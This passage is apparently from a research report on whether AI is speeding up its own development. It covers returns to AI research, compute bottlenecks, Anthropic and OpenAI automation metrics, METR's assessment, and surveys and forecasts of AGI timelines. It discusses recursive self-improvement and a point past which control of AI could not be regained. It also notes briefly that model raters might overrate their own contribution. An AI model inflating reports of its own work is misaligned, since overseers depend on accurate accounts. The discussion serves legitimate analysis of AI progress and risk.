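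The top row, with r = 1.25, can't continue forever, because the formula fits infinitely many doublings into a little over six years. Software can get only so much work out of a chip, so r must eventually fall below 1 and an explosion would stop. Nobody knows whether it would stop slightly above human ability or very far above it.

### How large r might be

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew. If effort doubled while the software became 2.4 times as efficient, r was about 1.25. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software. Their estimate was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and above 1 for some other fields, including computer vision. In most cases, the estimates were too uncertain to tell whether the true value was above or below 1.

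Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson reviewed such estimates in a 2025 report for the research organisation Forethought, and thought r was more likely than not to be above 1 for AI software. In a related model from the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden treated values from 0.4 to 3.6 as plausible. That range includes both a slowdown, with each doubling taking 1.5 times as long as the last, and a rapid acceleration, with each taking about a sixth as long.

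The data are also poor. Researchers can count a field's scientists or papers, but these counts don't distinguish brilliant ideas from routine ones. And past values may not hold for automated research, because a million copies of one model might think of the same ideas and get in each other's way more than a million different people would.

### When computing power runs short

The formula also assumes that AI researchers need nothing except time to think. In practice, people test ideas about AI by training models, which takes chips and electricity. Suppose that research depends equally on the amount of thinking and the amount of computing power:

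research speed = √(thinking × computing power)

If the company can't get more chips, doubling the amount of thinking makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling of cumulative research then takes 2^(1 − r/2) times as long as the last. With r = 1.25 that is about 1.3, so progress slows. It would speed up only if r were above 2. Past estimates of r may not account for this limit, because in most of the fields studied, computing power was growing along with the number of researchers.

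A strict bottleneck would limit progress even more. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for training runs that nobody can shorten, infinitely fast researchers would finish the project only twice as fast. Erdil found values of r above 1 in some fields, but argues that experiments are likely to slow the loop in this way.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a new method halves the computing power needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, or learn more from small ones. But some ideas work in small models and fail in large ones, and the full-size models a company might want to test ideas on keep getting larger.

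In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data on staff and computing power at four AI companies to estimate how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research. In one version of their analysis, it could do so easily. In another, which accounted for the growing size of experiments at the leading companies, it could hardly do so at all. The answer depends on how much full-size experiments matter, which can't be determined from their data.

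In August 2026 OpenAI restricted where its staff could run its Astra models, and within a week the computing power going to one kind of Astra training fell by 59%. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers made up for about 85% of the fall by running more work on other models. They evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for chips, which is a small hint that computing power was limiting their research.

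### What the companies count

Nobody can observe r directly, but AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Each company defines its own measures, and the definitions matter more than the percentages.

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Merged code has passed review and become part of the company's software. The figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do. A compiler, which translates a programmer's code into instructions for a chip, writes nearly all of those instructions but doesn't design the software.

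Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is more informative because it covers more than typing code. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) explains that Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of it from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the tasks in the index ran without a person. Anthropic also used its own models as raters, so a model that overrated its own contribution would raise the score.

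OpenAI claimed on 6 September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can handle clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition does not include a success rate. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. These facts are consistent with the claim, since an intern can need help, but they make it fairly weak. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028.

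Ten weeks later OpenAI published a second report with the same main title. From March to October, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* shows, the share of research tasks that agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Some of that rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The rate also varied greatly with the kind of work:

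| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

Much of the work near the top of the table is watching and explaining, while the work near the bottom is building things other people will depend on. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that researchers have to supervise agents closely, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

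Figures on how much people use the agents are weaker evidence about research. In August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 working days for every working day of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science. Agents can spend hours on a dead end, and a researcher who runs 16 of them at once may discard most of what they produce. Experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI had far more computing power by then than in January 2025, when it began counting.

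### What researchers would give up, and whose ideas they use

OpenAI also asked its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI surveyed 101 people. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

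These answers allow a rough estimate of how much the agents help. Losing 40% of a team should reduce its output by at most about 40%. If 60% of the team with agents produces as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply output by at most 1/0.6, or about 1.7. The respondents may not have thought the hypothetical question through, but a multiplier of up to 1.7 is at least plausible. Computing power also seems somewhat scarcer than colleagues, since the respondents were willing to part with less of it.

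The survey concerns output, and most of that output may come from carrying out people's ideas. OpenAI asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its latest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another reported having the main idea but said it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring still credited all the ideas they named to people.

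This change is small, and the evidence for it is what a few people remember. But it is more relevant to an intelligence explosion than the amount of code AI systems write, because they would need to choose what to try in order to keep improving AI without people. OpenAI's researchers think they are still better at this than the agents, though one had no confidence that people would stay ahead for long.

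### OpenAI's finding on self-improvement

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, including AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. It reaches the next threshold, Critical, if it can fully automate AI research. Critical is also met if a company produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months.

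On 17 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The safety document for both, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), concludes that Astra meets the High threshold for self-improvement and Sol does not, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). No model OpenAI had previously released to the public had met that threshold.

In 2025, OpenAI tested GPT-5 for this threshold with tasks that included entering machine learning competitions, reproducing the results of published research papers, and diagnosing real problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects by a day or more. Like other benchmarks, these tasks have right answers, so they can't measure how much a model helps a researcher over a month of ordinary work.

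A poll in OpenAI's November report comes closer to the wording of the threshold. Of 28 researchers asked whether they would rather have the company's latest internal model or a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024, 27 chose the latest model. The poll is small, the respondents work for the company that made the model, and an internal model may be better than the one on sale. Respondents may also have preferred the model for reasons other than its engineering skill, such as that it needs no management and is available at any hour.

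The finding is still more credible than a typical boast, because a High rating obliges OpenAI to apply stricter safeguards. Mowshowitz gives the company credit for admitting it. But a research engineer mostly builds what someone else has decided to build. A model could be as useful as one good assistant, and so meet the High threshold, while being unable to run a research project and far from smarter than the people it assists.

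### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure whether AI development as a whole has become faster, which counting tasks and polling staff can't show. It worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and its central estimate was 1.9 times the pace of the previous year and a half. The same study found that the company's version of the Epoch index had risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

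METR's data covered models that Anthropic had not released, including three that finished training between July and October. This probably explains why METR's figure is higher than earlier ones. Anthropic had reported a figure of 1.7 times when it released a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and Zvi Mowshowitz notes an estimate of at least 1.5 times from six weeks before METR's report.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. The lower figure is consistent with Naam's point that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. OpenAI's figures also suggest a modest speedup. Its internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year for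 released models since late 2024.

METR also had to work out how much of the acceleration was due to AI. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively put AI's share at 80%. By that estimate, AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it had been:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave a much higher figure, estimating that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, and its own trial in early 2025 supports that judgment, since programmers in the trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. But the two figures can both be right. If AI makes 45% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes only 1.7 times as fast.

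Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what was speeding up the work would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. That may well be true, but without the evidence outsiders can't check whether METR read it correctly, and METR's own researchers were unsure how to interpret some of it.

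Anthropic's published conclusion was more cautious. In an August statement quoted in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in a private version the company put its central estimate just under 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR believes the company has already crossed.

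### Research without people

AI could greatly speed up research as an assistant even if it cannot do research alone. In a test that METR published in November 2024, AI agents and 61 human experts worked on the same seven research-engineering problems. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the agents. These agents found decent solutions quickly but benefited much less than the experts from extra time.

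In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran a test closer to real research. They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the cases with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the outcome was similar.

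Two cases are too few to yield a success rate, and both companies have released better models since. But the result fits accounts from inside the companies. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions. At OpenAI, high-level planning makes up only a tiny part of what the company's agents write. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* quotes METR's view that there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

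### Whether the loop has started

Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research does not show that an intelligence explosion has begun. Under the formula, progress gets faster when AI first takes over part of the research, whether r is 1.25 or 0.75. After that, the rise feeds on itself if r is 1.25 and fades if r is 0.75. Following one doubling, the next takes about 10 months in the first case and about 14 in the second. That difference is too small to detect in a year of data when estimates of the current speedup range from 1.3 to 3 times.

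The formula also describes a company where AI does all the research, and no company is close to that. As long as people choose the projects and check the results, their time limits the whole process. OpenAI says of its own figures that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' effort.

METR saw no major obstacle in ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

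The measured acceleration is still evidence for "soon", partly because it surprised people who had studied the question. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. We might assume that a speed-up of this size had a 60% chance of appearing by now if general superiority is near, and a 40% chance if it is decades away. The likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, which would raise a 38% belief in the forecast to about 48%. A higher ratio would count some evidence twice, because METR measured the acceleration with benchmark scores.

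Evidence that AI was supplying the ideas would justify a larger change. If OpenAI's researchers credited agents with most of the central ideas behind a new model, and the company's pace of progress then kept rising without faster growth in staff or chips, that would be hard to explain unless the loop was running largely by itself. If agents took over nearly all the engineering and the pace levelled off at about twice its old level, the more likely explanation would be that r is below 1, or that experiments and human judgement are the bottleneck.

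## Surveys, forecasts and their record

Researchers have been predicting when AI will reach human level since the 1950s, and none of the predicted dates that have passed was right. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction. The theorem arguably took 39 years, until a program at Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, in 1996. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

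Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed a database of 257 predictions about AI and found 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern was the same for experts, amateurs and forecasts that had already failed. A date about 20 years away is close enough to make the subject urgent but far enough away that few people will remember to check the prediction.

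Armstrong and Sotala compared each of their 95 dates with the forecaster's life expectancy and found the dates scattered widely on both sides. The record therefore isn't explained by forecasters hoping to live to see the event, although this is a popular explanation. The idea became known as the Maes–Garreau law on little more than anecdotal evidence. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers, and the predicted dates roughly matched the years in which the forecasters would turn 70.

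Past failed forecasts are weaker evidence against today's forecast than they seem, because people would probably have spent decades making premature predictions whether systems smarter than their creators were coming in 2030 or in 2130. The failures are better evidence that an eminent researcher's word is not enough reason to trust a date.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". AI Impacts defines this more strictly than many other surveys have, as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It tells respondents to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage,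 such as serving on a jury.

It also asks a separate group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. The table gives the year by which each survey's combined forecast reached 50%:

| Survey | Answers analysed | Response rate | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
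| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives the sample sizes, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the results for 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent invitations for the latest edition to 19,874 email addresses in December 2024, received 2,052 answers, and removed those of people it had invited by mistake. It published the results only in September 2026, so the respondents had seen almost none of the past two years' test scores and mathematical proofs when they answered.

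Respondents in 2016 put machines that can do every task 45 years away, and respondents in 2024 put them 18 years away, so the predicted date moved from 2061 to 2042. If researchers always placed the event about 20 years away out of habit, the date would have moved eight years later instead. They were evidently responding to something else, most likely the arrival of ChatGPT and its successors, since the largest change came between 2022 and 2023.

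### Why jobs came 69 years after tasks

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the respondents in 2023 put the automation of all occupations 69 years after the automation of all tasks. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) say in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that they don't know why. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and name a job that machines would take over last. Thinking about a surgeon may make automation seem further off than thinking about "every task". Some respondents may also have counted physical work only when the question mentioned occupations, or ignored the instruction to disregard whether the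 machines would be adopted.

The two forecasts differed much less for the near future. Respondents gave a 10% chance that machines could do every task by 2027 and a 10% chance that all occupations would be fully automated by 2037. Most of the gap comes from people who thought full automation might take a century or more. The survey measured such distant forecasts badly. About half the respondents were asked only about set years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead and never later than 2073. For them, a date 93 years away depends on a curve that the researchers fitted to their answers.

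How the question is asked also makes a large difference, even when the event is the same. Some respondents named the years by which they thought machines able to do every task would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing. On average, they put the 50% point 17 years away. Others estimated the chance for set years, and their average reached 50% after 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight and arrived at 2047.

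Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that combining the answers takes further judgement. AI Impacts averages the probabilities respondents give for the event happening by each year, and its headline date is the year the average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of the event by 2040 at 90%, 30% and 30%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2040, even though two of the three think the event probably won't happen by then. Using the median answer instead would give a later date.

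### Panels, crowds and a small team

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same people repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to interpret. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters, who are people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May of that year. The typical expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. To count as AGI, a system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. Assuming AGI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

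That assumption makes the dates sound earlier than they are. If there is a 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, half of the total probability equals

0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%

of the probability in the cases where it does. The expert's overall chance therefore reaches 50% some time after 2050, when the conditional chance has risen from 50% to 62.5%.

In July 2026, volunteer forecasters on the website Metaculus gave much earlier dates. About 1,800 gave August 2028 for "weakly general AI", a single system that can pass a fairly easy conversation test, answer school mathematics questions and play an old video game, among other things. About 1,900 gave October 2032 for a harder version, which includes a two-hour conversation test and assembling a model car. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the expected wait on Metaculus had fallen from 50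 years to five by 2025, even for the version with robotics.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small survey of 103 AI researchers, which the online publication Cybernews ran in early October 2026. Of these researchers, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% expected it in three to five years. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample, which puts the median answer between 2029 and 2031. But 52.4% also thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which makes such early dates harder to justify.

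The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, makes far more detailed forecasts. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and cause an intelligence explosion in 2027. Its writers mostly expected this to take longer. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of them, says Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to 2028, by publication and describes the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" one.

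The AI Futures Project has since changed its dates repeatedly. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), released in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The new central dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, as 一色 reported in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*. In February 2026 the group graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). At that pace, the 33 months of progress the scenario placed between April 2025 and the end of 2027 would take about 50 months, until mid-2029.

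Then METR reported how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and in November 2026 the AI Futures Project published another update, which said that a system able to fully automate AI research would probably arrive in 2027. The group's forecast had therefore moved from 2027 or 2028 to the early 2030s and back in about 20 months, although the milestones were not exactly the same. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, disputes the new forecast and puts the chance of arrival in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%".

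The changes probably come from a single assumption about how much AI will speed up research before taking it over completely. The group said the dates it gave in December were later largely because it expected a smaller speed-up. METR then found a larger speed-up than most forecasters expected. As thezvi notes, small changes in how fast an exponential trend accelerates can greatly change when it reaches a given level.

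### Different events under similar names

The forecasts above cover more than 70 years, but they are forecasts of different things:

| Source | When asked | What has to happen | Even chance by | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI can fully automate AI research | 2027, to judge by thezvi's reply | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests | August 2028 | None |
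| Cybernews poll | October 2026 | AI matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 | None |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AI takes over coding at the leading company | May 2031 | None |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including a robotics task | October 2032 | None |
| AI Futures Project | December 2025 | AI is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks | July 2034 | None |
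| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 | Science continues without major disruption |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 | AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 | The same |
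| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 | None |

Forecast dates generally get later as the standard moves from a list of tests to every task or every occupation, and even a small change in what counts as "nearly all" can shift them. For *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked attendees of three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate most of the work people are paid to do. The median answers gave a 50% chance of automating 90% of tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50. In these forecasts, going from 90% to 99% takes as long as reaching 90%, as we would expect if general superiority depends on a system's weakest skills.

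Definitions explain only part of the spread. AI Impacts' date of 2042 is earlier than the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, even though its standard is stricter because "every task" includes physical ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often disagree greatly about dates. The remaining disagreement is largely about whether skill at tasks whose results can be checked will carry over to other tasks.

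### Forecasting from computing power

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now at METR, estimated how much computing it would take to train a "transformative" AI, one that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computing, rather than asking people for a date. She called her reference points biological anchors because several of them come from the brain or from evolution.

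One anchor is the computing a person's brain does while growing up. If the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Cotra estimated, then over roughly 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, it performs

10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations

At the other extreme, she estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her other anchors fell in between. She weighted each anchor, projected falling hardware prices, better algorithms and rising budgets, and estimated an even chance by about 2050. Two years later she moved the date to 2040.

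GPT-4 was not as capable as an adult, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train it, some 20 times the figure for a human upbringing. We can therefore reject the simplest reading of the lowest anchor, that a system trained with as much computation as a human upbringing will be as capable as an adult. Cotra gave that anchor little weight, so this doesn't refute her forecast. But such a model can't give a precise date, because its anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷.

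The faster computing grows, the less a forecast date shifts when the estimate of the computing needed is wrong. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the computing used to train the largest models was growing four- to fivefold each year. At 4.5 times a year, a tenfold error in the amount needed moves the date by about a year and a half. If budgets stopped growing and the only gain came from hardware performance per dollar doubling every two and a half years, the same error would move it by more than eight years.

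Forecasters expect extra computing to help because of scaling laws, which are regularities in how a model's errors fall as its training grows. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that, for the language models they trained, the error in predicting text followed roughly

error ∝ computing^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing reduces the error to about 89% of its previous value (a factor of 10^(−0.05)), and a thousand times reduces it to about 71%. The improvement is small but has been very regular. However, the law is about predicting text, so forecasters can't use it to determine what error rate corresponds to designing a good experiment, or whether any does.

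### Power, chips and data

Training compute can't keep growing at this rate forever. In 2024 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI examined what might stop the growth by 2030 and found that the tightest limits were the supplies of electricity and chips. They concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably still be feasible by then. A 2025 report by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute estimated that the largest run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts, roughly the output of 4 to 16 large nuclear reactors.

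Text may run out as well. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that developers who use 100 times the computing should make both the model and its training data about 10 times as large. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion in 2024. Using the whole stock would therefore mean 20 times the data, which would support 20 × 20 = 400 times the computing. If computing grows 4.5 times a year, that takes four years. Villalobos and his colleagues estimated that models would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032. A shortage of text would constrain developers less than a shortage of power, because models can also learn from video, from text that other models write, and from attempts at problems with checkable answers.

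Money is a harder limit. Epoch AI found that the cost of the largest training runs had been growing by a factor of about 2.4 a year. At that rate, if the largest run in 2027 cost $1 billion, the largest in 2035 would cost about $1 trillion, which few companies or governments could pay.

These limits make the next few years unusually important for the forecast. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours argued in 2025 that AI will either become capable enough by about 2030 to keep investment growing, or progress will slow. The chance of AGI in any given year would then be high for a while and lower afterwards. Suppose the yearly chance is 10% from 2027 to 2031 and 3% after that. By the end of 2031 the total is

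1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

and it doesn't reach 50% until 2037. If the yearly chance in the first five years is 13% instead of 10%, the total reaches 50% by the end of 2031. Two forecasters who barely disagree about the coming year can therefore give medians six years apart, and one small piece of news can move a published date by as much.

### Recent forecasts that were too slow or too fast

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests and in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid professional forecasters to predict the best AI score on MATH, a set of competition problems, for June 2022. They predicted 12.7%, and the score was 50.3%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to achieve a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance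 and AI experts 8.6%. It happened in July 2025. That result favours the experts' forecast over the superforecasters' by a likelihood ratio of nearly 4 to 1, though neither group did well.

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had worked out with Claude. The proof has passed the computer checks, but the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, still lists the problem as unsolved. If the proof stands, the forecast was probably too late by decades, though a sceptic could object that Alpöge guided the work. The 2016 respondents did better on school essays, which they expected machines to be able to write by 2026. ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022.

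Predictions about what AI will do in workplaces have often set dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned tally, lists five prominent forecasts that it considers settled. It counts only the forecast of an Olympiad medal as a success. It counts as failures Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code. The compilers chose especially well-publicized predictions, so we can infer little about forecasters in general from the success rate of one in five.

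Amodei's forecast was also close for his own company, Anthropic, where Claude wrote over 80% of the merged code by May 2026. Hinton was much closer to being right about the task of reading scans than about the radiologist's whole job. Software has become very good at finding abnormalities in scans, but his prediction failed because radiologists also talk to doctors, handle unusual cases and take responsibility for the diagnosis.

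This pattern may explain part of the gap between AI Impacts' forecasts for tasks and for occupations. In recent years, people who expect test scores to rise quickly but jobs to change slowly have been more accurate than people who expect both to move at the same speed. If the pattern holds, forecasts based on benchmarks will be most reliable for work that resembles a benchmark, and the median forecast for "every occupation" could be well after the date when AI does research mathematics better than mathematicians.

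### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

People who expect advanced AI soon are more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer questions about it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that of the 170 people who answered a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013, 72 came from a conference on artificial general intelligence and only 29 from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that people who had attended a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with more certainty, than people at two broader conferences.

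AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who has published in certain places, but most of them don't reply. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that a 15% response rate leaves room for a large bias, because researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues checked for this bias by comparing groups of researchers, and found that most had responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences such as where people work less likely, but it can't show whether those who didn't reply expect AGI later. For example, if 10% of researchers reply and half of them expect AGI by 2042, but only 30% of the others do, the share among all the researchers is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 30% = 32%.

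According to Portfolio, the latest edition probably underrepresents staff of the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less in the places where AI Impacts finds its respondents. Such staff know more about unreleased systems than anyone else, but they also own shares or hope to, and they work among people who share their expectations. In January 2026 the head of Claude Code said that "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code was AI-generated, according to Observer, while the company's own figure for May was over 80%. Klement on Investing's *How fast is AI going to develop?* discusses a survey in which AI experts expected more economic growth from AI than economists and superforecasters did, and suggests that the AI experts may have been partly promoting their own business.

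Academic researchers can be biased too. The 2023 respondents had to name a job that machines would take over last, and the most common type of answer was a computing or mathematical job like their own. Yet by late 2026, mathematics and programming were among the fields in which AI had advanced furthest. There is still an argument for their answer, since an AI that could do all AI research might quickly learn to do everything else.

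Forecasts that agree also aren't always independent. thezvi describes how, in November, many people moved their predicted dates earlier in response to METR's report on Anthropic. Someone who has already counted the test scores and METR's measurements has counted most of what the forecasters were responding to. The forecasts add only the forecasters' own judgement, which is divided. The AI Futures Project expects automated research in 2027, while the broader panels expect AGI around the middle of the century. A likelihood ratio close to 1 seems fair for the forecasts, which leaves a 48% belief roughly unchanged.

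## The argument that a crossroads is near

Even if forecasters agreed on when AI would surpass its makers, it would not follow that anyone has to decide anything now. People who say that humanity is near a crossroads are making a further claim, and they can mean three different things by it:

- Machines will soon do most of the work of improving AI.
- People will soon pass a point after which they could not regain control of AI systems.
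- Governments and companies can still choose how AI develops, but not for much longer.

To find out whether machines drive most AI progress, we need records from inside AI companies that show, for example, who had the main ideas behind each new model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* relies on internal evidence about the company's engineers. It concludes that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, has not fully arrived and is not inevitable, but could come before most institutions are ready for it.

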